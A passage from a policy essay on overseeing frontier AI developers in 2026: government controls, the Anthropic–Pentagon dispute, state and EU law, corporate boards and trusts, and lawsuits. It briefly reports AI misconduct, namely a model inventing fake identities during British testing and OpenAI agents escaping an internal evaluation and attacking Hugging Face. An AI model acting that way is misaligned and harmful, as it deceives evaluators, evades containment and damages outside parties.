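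In the June letter, the government appears to use only stopping power, but it soon had some influence over which customers could use the models. Such influence is part of directing power, which includes telling a developer whom to build for. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but excludes the Democratic National Committee, or who delays one company's model while a competitor his family has invested in releases its own. There is no evidence that either abuse has happened. But a government could do both without ordering a company to change a model, so limiting an overseer to stopping power is not enough if the overseer can also make exceptions.

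### Rules the public cannot read

The administration said it had finished the voluntary framework by August 1 but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked for the text on August 7 and sued on September 1. The group complained in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) that the government had not disclosed which companies were taking part or what legal authority it was using. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organizations from the left and the right then asked the administration to publish the framework. Democrats in Congress were still pressing for its publication in October.

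The lawsuit produced an index but no documents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials refused to release key records despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the government told Protect Democracy on October 30 that all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, were exempt from disclosure. One is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. The government cited exemptions for classified material, information protected by other laws, and privileged internal discussions.

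Some secrecy is sensible. A list of the hacking skills that government testers look for could help a hacker, and a developer that knew the tests in advance could train its model to pass them. There seems to be much less reason to hide the legal authority for the framework from the public, or how a company can contest a decision. The government could publish those parts and keep the tests secret.

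Anthropic could redact METR's findings, but METR could still tell readers how much was missing. The US government is withholding the rules of its own framework, and no independent evaluator has read them and reported back. Among other open questions, Conner asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. This matters because Britain's AI Security Institute caught Claude Mythos 5 inventing fake identities. If the framework kept models from the British testers, the US government would have removed another overseer while taking on that role itself.

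### Anthropic against the Pentagon

The dispute over military uses of Claude was the clearest test of who checks the government. In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions on military use and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but refused to allow Claude to be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

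On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either declare the company a "supply chain risk" to national security or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal supply chain risk designation followed in early March.

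The Pentagon's side has a serious argument. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and a company that could veto military operations would hold a worrying amount of power, especially if no rival could replace it. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" his department. But Anthropic accepted that military decisions belonged to the Pentagon and offered to help it switch to another supplier. Its restrictions were only a contract term. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the military used Claude.

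Anthropic went to two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws. It sued in San Francisco on March 9, and Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and had failed to give it a hearing beforehand. The government's only justification was a four-page memo written after two of the three actions in question. The memo relied on the claim that Anthropic kept a back door into its models, which the government had since dropped. Lin also noted that the Pentagon, despite portraying Anthropic as a saboteur, had told it "we are very close here" as they continued to negotiate a contract.

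In the other case, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., declined on April 8 to suspend the second designation, although it thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted Hegseth's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

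Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13. In late November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant one, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but the ruling may not be final.

Two courts looked at much the same conduct and disagreed about whether it was retaliation. The outcome is still better than critics of the courts in Katyal's time might have expected. Bush's military tribunals lasted almost five years before the Supreme Court ruled on them, while Lin blocked the measures in front of her within a month. But one designation remained in force for the rest of the year, and Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business. A smaller company might have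 given in before any judge ruled.

Government actions that last only a few weeks can often avoid court review. The June export controls ended too quickly for a court to check them. Lin took 17 days to issue her first order, which took effect a week later. At that pace, a suit filed on June 12 would have led to an order taking effect on July 6, five days after Fable returned. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules for challenging agencies in court, though constitutional claims remain possible.

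### How much one year in one country can show

These events involved one president, a handful of companies and an existing quarrel, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often governments abuse control over AI. Another administration might have used the same powers more carefully, or not at all. Nobody knows whether the June controls, which cut off public access to the models for 18 days, prevented a cyberattack.

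A few cases can still show what is possible. Within ten days, and without a new law, one government went from saying it had no licensing requirement to forcing a withdrawal. The same government also tried to make a developer accept uses the developer thought unsafe, so the fear that an overseer will want the power to direct developers has some basis in fact. A court overturned some of the government's actions.

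The courts could do this because Anthropic was a separate company with its own lawyers, money and legal rights. If the government had owned Anthropic, the dispute over surveillance and weapons would have been an argument inside the executive branch, and the president could have ended it by replacing the company's leaders. This is a strong practical reason against nationalization, or at least a reason to give some members of any national project a legal right to sue the government.

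The government also had alternatives to Anthropic. Hegseth pointed out that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI signed a contract for classified work the day after the Pentagon acted against Anthropic. A threat to stop buying from a dominant developer would be much less credible, and the Defense Production Act would become more attractive because it compels a company to keep supplying. A government that depended on one developer might therefore find it easier to direct that developer than to stop it.

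### Congress and the president's veto

Congress played little part in 2026. Senators sent letters, and a House committee questioned Kessler, but only after the controls had ended. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 and have promised comprehensive AI legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, who expects the administration to veto anything they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may now cooperate. Unless enough of them do, the president can keep an informal licensing system in place by vetoing any law that would replace it, a use of the veto that worried Katyal.

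### A pledge without penalties

Governments have also tried weaker measures. On September 29 the White House announced its Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that Anthropic signed. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to his own plan for embedded evaluators. The accord has no penalties, so a company that ignores it risks only embarrassment and the government's displeasure.

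The administration's displeasure may matter more to companies than the text of the accord. After June, a company could reasonably suspect that an administration able to use export controls would remember who had cooperated. This might make the accord effective, but it would also let the president decide what counted as a breach and how to respond. Under a published law with a modest fine, companies would at least know what was prohibited and what the penalty was.

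Anthropic had committed to embedded evaluators before the accord. The accord would deserve more credit if it led a company with no such plans to admit them.

### California's disclosure law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 1, 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also summarize for the office their assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. This last duty is unusual and valuable because outsiders otherwise learn little about unreleased models.

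*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Governments risk locking in bad rules if they act too early and allowing serious harm if they wait. The law therefore lets companies, which have most of the expertise, choose their own safety practices, but requires them to disclose evidence that the state can check. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

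The law also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. This is meant to keep internal critics at the company and connect them to the state. But the protection has the weakness that Hastings-Woodhouse saw in federal law, because employees must reasonably believe that the danger is "specific and substantial".

SB 53 gives California no power to block a release or a training run. The law's strongest sanction is a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Under the simple deterrence formula, that penalty would not deter a violation worth more than $1 million to the company, even if the state caught every violation. Anthropic's estimate of its losses from the Pentagon's blacklisting is thousands of times higher than the maximum penalty. A public finding that a company had lied about safety could cost it far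 more than the fine, but only if customers or politicians cared.

Companies may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. This is better than allowing unexplained redactions, because an investigator can later compare the two versions.

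The law's first year provides little evidence of how well it works. The state's first annual summary of incident reports is not due until January 2027, and it will be anonymous and aggregated, so the public may never learn which company had which problem. According to the Carnegie report, California still needs better ways to evaluate models, needs to make sure companies report enough about serious incidents, and should prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The small number of experts is another difficulty. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since moved to Anthropic, another to California's Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers to OpenAI.

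### The European AI Office

The European Union has more formal power over AI models than California or the US federal government. Its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises their providers. Providers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft.

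Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a company to fix a problem. If necessary, it can restrict a model or make the company withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $100 billion, the maximum fine is $3 billion. A fine that large would matter, but it would not deter the violation worth $10 billion in the earlier example, even if the office were certain to detect it.

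These are stopping powers, and unlike the June letter, they come with published grounds, a right to be heard and an appeal to the EU's courts. Still, an office that can repeatedly demand changes as a condition of keeping a model on the market can influence the model's design. The enforcement powers were four months old at the start of December, and European investigations of large technology companies often take years, so there is no real record yet of how the office handles an urgent danger.

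The office's reach is also limited. It can keep a model out of Europe, which is costly for a company that sells there, but the Act largely exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. A dominant American developer that used its best model only internally could mostly ignore the office. Even so, a foreign overseer has the advantage that the US president does not appoint it. Foreign regulators can act before American ones, as China, the European Union and Canada did when they grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA.

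### A regulator paid for by the industry

Proposals for a permanent American overseer differ mainly in who would decide and what they would have to prove first. On July 14 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). The brokerage industry pays for FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency. Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan.

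Under Hassabis's proposal, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous hacking, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and would later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. The advantages are speed and expertise. Companies know how to test models, and an industry body could probably pay salaries that a government agency could not.

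The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* calls this a potentially reasonable answer but lists several unsolved problems. Rating agencies took money from the companies whose bonds they rated, and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to avoid such conflicts by having more public members than industry members on its board, but public members can acquire interests of their own. An AI body with early access to every company's models would also be a prime target for spies. It could become an arm of the intelligence agencies if it were too secretive, but without enough secrecy it could be unable to examine the most dangerous capabilities.

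The Council proposal would separate the body's functions so that no AI company's money pays for defining what "safe" means. Industry money would instead go to shared testing equipment. This is a good idea, and the Gujarat experiment suggests that shared funding can work. Auditors there became more honest when a central pool paid them and someone other than the plant assigned and checked them. But a pool works because no single plant controls it. If one developer came to dominate the industry, it would supply most of the money, and the regulator would again depend on the company it was supposed to judge.

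### What the government must prove

Anthropic proposed a very different check on the government in a draft bill that Politico published on October 16. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. After its fight with the Pentagon, Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved. In June, a court could have asked what the danger was and whether a complete withdrawal was necessary. The requirement would also make it much harder for a president to punish a company in secret.

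But the standard favours the developer whenever the evidence is unclear. Experts disagree about catastrophic AI risks, and the company would hold much of the evidence. The NRC's inspector general criticized that agency for appearing to want absolute proof before it shut down a reactor, and a court applying Anthropic's standard might demand similar proof. It would also be hard to show that a risk was imminent if the danger came from using the model to build a stronger one months later. Safety advocates called the draft too weak and disliked its wording on overriding state laws, which Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

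The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. It sees two bills before Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at parts of this. An override would need careful drafting. Congress can no longer use a legislative veto, so it would have to pass a law to lift a restriction, and the president could veto that law. A restriction that expired after, say, 30 days unless a court or Congress extended it would avoid this problem and stop a president from making an emergency measure permanent.

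### Amodei's November plan

On November 30 Amodei suggested giving the government considerably more power than Anthropic's leaked draft had. He still wants protection against "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", but through a well-defined administrative process. He proposes five parts:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
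2. Government agencies, or outside testers with a government licence, would have to test frontier models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps by making companies wait before they used a much stronger model to build the next one.
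5. The government would moderate how fast AI improves across the whole industry.

The second part covers models that a company never sells, a gap that makes Europe's law weak against a secretive developer. Amodei also thinks voluntary restraint is not enough, since one reckless company could endanger everyone. In the meantime, Anthropic has begun waiting 14 days after training each model before using it for research to improve later ones, about as long as METR had for running Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also moved the start of its next training run from November to January to improve its security and alignment work. Because these delays are voluntary, Anthropic can reverse them without outside permission, which is presumably why Amodei wants a law.

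Critics have reason to be suspicious of a plan from the head of a leading company. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Rules that slow everyone equally could protect its lead. Karpf mainly objected to letting the industry police itself, and the November plan partly answers this by giving the government the final decision. The conflict of interest remains, so Congress should get technical advice from people with no stake in Anthropic or its competitors.

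The other common objection to slowing down is that China would catch up. Amodei would pair slower American development with strict controls on chips, blocks on China's remote use of data centres, and better protection for model weights. These measures might preserve the American lead, but nobody knows how well they would work over several years. The argument for slowing down is easier to accept if the lead is large, as it would be for a dominant developer.

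| Arrangement | Who appoints those who decide | Who pays them | Who can stop a release | Who hears an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US practice in 2026 | The president, with Senate consent for top officials | Taxpayers | The Commerce Department, by letter | Federal courts, with limited review |
| FINRA-style body | Undecided; FINRA's board has a majority of public members | AI companies | The body, once its review is compulsory | Undecided; FINRA's disciplinary cases can go to the SEC and then the courts |
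| Anthropic's draft bill | The president and Senate, who choose federal judges | Taxpayers | A court, if the government shows imminent catastrophic risk | Higher courts |
| Center for American Progress's safeguards | Voters, who elect the president | Taxpayers | The president, temporarily | Courts, and perhaps Congress |
| Amodei's principles | Probably the president and Senate, for an agency's head | Taxpayers for the agency; undecided for outside testers | The government, after an administrative process | Probably federal courts |
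| European AI Office | The European Commission | The EU budget | The Commission, for the European market | EU courts |

Every American arrangement except possibly the FINRA-style body gives the president a large role in choosing the decision-makers. Anthropic's draft is weakest against a developer that hides evidence and strongest against a president who wants to misuse the power to stop models, because the government must first persuade federal judges, who serve for life. If it gets real access, the FINRA-style body is weakest against such a president but strongest against such a developer, because its testers could examine a model before anyone had to prove an emergency. A law could combine the two by letting technical testers order a short halt and requiring the government to convince a court before extending it.

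Amodei's fifth principle goes furthest towards giving government the power to direct AI development. To block a dangerous training run, the government has to judge one system, but to set the speed of progress, it has to decide how much AI should improve in a year. A fixed waiting period leaves officials little room to favour anyone, and a common limit on several companies at least treats them alike. But if only one company were at the frontier, an annual limit would in effect be an instruction to that company, and whoever set it would decide how soon the company's customers, including the government's own armed forces, got more powerful AI.

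## Outside boards, trustees and lawsuits

A company can create its own overseer by writing one into its charter or funding one through a trust. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all done something like this. Such an overseer needs no new law and does not owe its position to the president, but the company decides how much power to give it and can sometimes take that power back. Courts are harder for a company to weaken, but they can act only after someone sues.

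### The directors who dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. It later set up a business that could take investors' money, but the nonprofit's board kept control. The directors had a duty to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors, and could dismiss the chief executive. Few AI companies have had an overseer with stronger formal powers.

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They gave few details. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors lost their seats. A law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

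In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the directors had formal authority but not real authority. The employees who threatened to leave were using an internal check, the refusal to work, to protect their leader from the overseer. They had money at stake, since OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares, and the directors had given them little reason to think the dismissal was justified. An overseer therefore can't assume employees will take its side, and may need evidence it can show them.

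The directors also depended heavily on a few insiders. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Ilya Sutskever, a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, testified in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying. Much of the material came from another executive, Mira Murati. After the dismissal, both Sutskever and Murati signed the employees' letter calling on the board to resign, so the board lost its main informants within days.

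A 2024 Lawfare article argues that the nonprofit board model failed at OpenAI, and that AI companies should protect internal overseers the way American law protects the heads of independent agencies. Such protection would help a critic whom the chief executive wanted to dismiss, but it would not have done much for the OpenAI directors who gave up their seats under pressure because the alternative was to govern a company with hardly any staff.

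### Conditions from Delaware and California

In late 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the business. OpenAI is a Delaware corporation based in California, and the attorneys general of both states supervise charities. After talks with them, OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025. The restructuring it completed in October turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors.

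Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, agreed, on several conditions, not to object, and California's, Rob Bonta, obtained similar commitments. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The Safety and Security Committee stays under the Foundation and can require safeguards, including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own rules would allow the release. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see the same information as its directors. OpenAI must also give Delaware advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

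These conditions give the committee the power to call a halt and good access to information. They do less to make the Foundation independent, because they require only two of its directors, including the committee's chair, to stay off the company's board. Most of the Foundation's directors can therefore sit on the board of the company they oversee.

Enforcement is another weakness. *AI Alignment Is a Governance Problem*, a blog post, questions whether a check confined to two attorneys general is enough when the organization and its investors have strong incentives to override a safety judgement. Jennings and Bonta had strong leverage in 2025 because OpenAI wanted to restructure and they could have gone to court to stop it. They would have less leverage over a company that wanted nothing from them, though they could still sue if it broke its commitments.

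### The safety committee since the restructuring

The committee faced a difficult test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal evaluation and attacked Hugging Face. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) summarizes an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, which found that around 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board and around 700 took part in the attack. The committee's power to block a release does not help much with this kind of accident, because the model was still in testing. The committee can also review OpenAI's safety practices, but to prevent the attack it would have had to find the weakness before the agents did.

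According to Сизов's *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on TechCrunch's coverage, the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model. By early September, its chair, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, had not commented publicly on the recent incidents. OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his view of them.

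The committee may have been active, but Just Security points out that its decisions are not public, and that despite having the committee, OpenAI added mental health features to ChatGPT when former employees and others had urged caution. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September after internal tests, and outsiders cannot tell whether the committee insisted on this, agreed with it or merely heard about it. An overseer whose decisions are secret cannot easily build the public support that the 2023 directors lacked.

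The committee gained a well-qualified critic on September 9, when Paul Christiano, who helped develop a standard method for training language models with human feedback, joined it and the Foundation's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He asked people to judge all developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and did not offer his membership as evidence that OpenAI was safe.

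Christiano used to work at OpenAI, was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and founded the research centre from which METR emerged. His career suggests that few people have the expertise to oversee AI developers from outside.

### Anthropic's trustees

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who elect some of its directors. Anthropic designed this power to grow in stages until the trustees could choose a majority of the board. The power is serious but slow to use. The trustees can't order a halt to a training run. If they thought the company was being reckless, they would have to elect directors who agreed with them, and those directors would have to overrule or replace the chief executive.

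The trustees have had better information than this limited power might suggest. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes the May 2025 version of Anthropic's safety policy, which required the company to consult the trustees about changes to the policy and send them its reports on what its models could do and how well its safeguards worked. For some deployments, the trustees also received the decision and any internal and external feedback before Anthropic went ahead. But the chief executive and another executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, made the final decision.

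In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) note that Anthropic has not published the agreement that governs the Trust, that trustees serve one-year terms, and that shareholders can override the arrangement. The override is a bigger problem than the short terms, because the trustees choose their own successors, in consultation with the company. Anthropic has said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Shareholders are most likely to agree on such a change when the trustees are about to do something expensive, which is when the trustees most need protection.

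The Trust's best-known acts are its appointments to Anthropic's board. It elected Jay Kreps, a co-founder of a data software company, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. These appointments show that the trustees have used their main legal power, but not that they would use it against Anthropic's leaders.

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its safety policy and removed its promises to pause unilaterally. The old policy gave the trustees a right to be consulted about such a change, but not to veto it. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining its reasons at length, which some other companies did not do when they weakened their frameworks. The explanation helps outsiders judge the change, but a promise that the company can withdraw after consulting the trustees is a weak restraint on a leader who wants to withdraw it.

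### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has a longer record. *Why Don't All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?*, by Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, traces its origins to 2018, when scandals over privacy and political interference had damaged trust in Facebook and the company alone decided what billions of people could post. The Board started taking cases in 2020. Its rulings on individual posts bind Meta unless carrying them out would break the law. It can also recommend policy changes, which Meta must respond to but can reject.

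The Board's most famous case concerned Donald Trump, whom Facebook suspended indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. In May the Board agreed that Facebook had been right to suspend him, but found that its rules did not provide for an indefinite suspension. The Board gave Facebook six months to reach a new decision, according to Tech Policy Press. Facebook set a two-year suspension the next month. The Board made a powerful company follow its own rules, but it left the choice of penalty to the company.

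Meta controlled much of the Board's information. The Board asked Facebook 46 questions in the Trump case, and Facebook refused to answer seven and answered two only partly. Some of these were about how Facebook's design choices had affected the spread of Trump's posts. Later that year a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked documents about a programme called cross-check, which gave posts by many prominent users extra review. The Board then concluded that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about the programme. Like the surveillance court, the Board learned of a serious omission because an insider with access to the records was willing to disclose them.

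According to Just Security, Meta is the only contributor to the trust that funds the Board. A trust is better than an annual payment, since Meta can't punish an unpopular ruling by withholding salaries. But the money eventually runs out, and the Board then depends on Meta to add more. In January 2025, Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The Board later criticized the company for announcing the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure. It could still rule on posts under the new rules, but it couldn't block the rules themselves.

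Some members of the Board now recommend similar bodies for AI. In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Nossel (2026) draws on her experience as a member to consider what effective oversight would require. Her title refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. This worked because he had told the crew to ignore him if he asked to be released. Meta has accepted this kind of constraint only for decisions about individual posts.

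An overseer also needs a clear standard to apply. In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, Nossel criticizes Anthropic's document on how it wants its models to behave for being about "vibes, not rights". The Oversight Board could rule on Trump's suspension partly because Facebook had published rules with defined penalties. A board deciding whether a model was "safe enough" would find it much harder to show that the company had broken a rule. It would also need a way to act before a release, whereas the Oversight Board can restore a wrongly deleted post afterwards.

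### What Musk's lawsuit brought out

Courts can force a company to produce documents and make its leaders testify under oath. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued in 2024. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying its charitable purpose, and sought damages for OpenAI's charitable arm and Altman's removal from the board. OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, and that Musk was suing because he could not control it.

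The case produced thousands of pages of internal documents, according to CTech's *Inside the Musk-OpenAI trial*, including Brockman's 2017 diary, in which he wondered whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would choose. The Standard's *Elon Musk trial against Sam Altman to reveal OpenAI power struggle* quotes another entry, in which Brockman asked himself what would take him to a billion dollars. By the trial, his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. Sutskever also testified about his memo in this case.

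The three-week trial began in late April 2026. Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, testified about the decision to dismiss Altman. Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) reported that former directors criticized his honesty. Altman told the court that OpenAI's founders had not thought AGI "could be under the control of any one person", according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). So both sides, at least in court, treated control by one person as something to avoid.

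On May 18 the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day and dismissed the claims. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure (Fortune, 2026) or whether Microsoft had helped it do so (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*).

The public learned more about the 2023 dismissal from Musk's lawsuit than from the directors at the time, but only about two and a half years later, after OpenAI had replaced most of the board and completed its restructuring. The documents released in the lawsuit were also those relevant to Musk's claims, which concerned promises and money far more than the safety of OpenAI's models.

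Musk had a conflict of interest in suing to enforce a charity's purpose, because he owned a competing AI company, xAI. A rival has the money and motive to sue, but can also use the lawsuit to slow a competitor. A dominant developer would have no such rival. Attorneys general could still sue it, but few private plaintiffs could afford years of litigation.

### How long other lawsuits have taken

Other plaintiffs have found it hard to get a ruling against an AI company. In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's claim that OpenAI had induced an engineer to steal its trade secrets, because xAI had not shown this (South China Morning Post, *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). In September, an appeals court ruled against anonymous programmers who accused OpenAI and Microsoft of taking their source code. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft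 Win Over Source Code Suit*, the programmers had not properly told the court that they wanted to pursue a theory about what went into the AI.

State attorneys general have done better against social media companies. In August 2026 Meta settled a suit by a coalition of states over harm to children. *Unpacking the Public Health Turn in Internet Regulation* (Alvarez Ugarte, 2026) explains that Meta agreed to limit design features that keep young people engaged and to collect less data about children. New Mexico separately won a judgment against Meta. These results go well beyond what the Oversight Board could have ordered. They also show that a lawsuit about past harm can give officials influence over how a company builds its products.

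| Case | Filed | Result | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI against OpenAI | September 2025 | Dismissed, June 2026 | 9 months |
| Musk against OpenAI | August 2024 | Dismissed after trial, May 2026 | 21 months |
| State attorneys general against Meta | October 2023 | Settled, August 2026 | 34 months |
| Programmers against OpenAI and Microsoft | November 2022 | Dismissal upheld on appeal, September 2026 | 46 months |

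Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed in October. Tech Policy Press reported that the states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has strong protections for younger users. If the October suits take as long as the one against Meta, they will end in August 2029. The states may obtain internal documents well before then, but the model they are suing over will probably be obsolete.

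Slabe proposes a new corporate crime for preventable harm by AI agents. Prosecutors can demand documents without waiting for a victim to sue, and managers may fear a criminal conviction more than a fine. The threat could make companies more careful, but a prosecution would still come after the harm. Prosecutors would also have to show that the company could have prevented it, which is hard without employees who warned about the danger at the time.

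### Twelve safety frameworks

If outside checks replaced internal ones, companies that promise a lot of outside scrutiny might promise few internal checks. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, provide a rough way to look for this pattern. They scored twelve companies' published safety frameworks on 65 criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means the framework does not mention a practice, and 100% means it meets the highest standard. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

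| Company | Internal audit | External audit | Board risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| G42 | 25% | 90% | 0% |
| Meta | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Amazon | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| xAI | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Magic | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Naver | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| Cohere | 0% | 25% | 0% |

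Companies that promise more external auditing do not generally promise less internal auditing. Across all twelve companies, the correlation between the two scores is about 0.26, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. OpenAI and Amazon score 50% for external audit and zero for internal audit. But G42, an Emirati company, and Anthropic have the two highest scores for external audit and share second place for internal audit. They also have the highest scores for letting employees speak up.

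OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean company, each score 90% for board committees and 0% for internal audit. Across the twelve companies, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.19, which is too weak to show that companies use one in place of the other. But OpenAI's and Naver's scores suggest that a board may have strong powers on paper without an internal auditor to tell it what is going on.

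Twelve documents are weak evidence for either conclusion. Leaving out Microsoft alone raises the correlation between internal and external audit from 0.26 to about 0.71. The scores also depend on judgement, and SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which got the highest score for external audit. Anthropic has since replaced the policy that Stelling and colleagues scored.

More importantly, the scores measure what companies wrote, not what they do. Internal audit is standard at publicly listed companies, so Amazon, Meta and NVIDIA presumably have internal auditors even though their frameworks don't mention them in this role. A high score may also reflect a weaker commitment than it suggests. Anthropic's 75% was for a roughly annual outside review of whether it had followed its procedures, not whether they kept anyone safe. None of the companies was dominant, so the comparison can't show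 what a developer would promise without competitors to keep up with.

All twelve companies scored 0% for a commitment not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. In a later agreement with METR, Anthropic improved on this by giving up a veto, but it kept the right to redact.

### Auditors who report to the board

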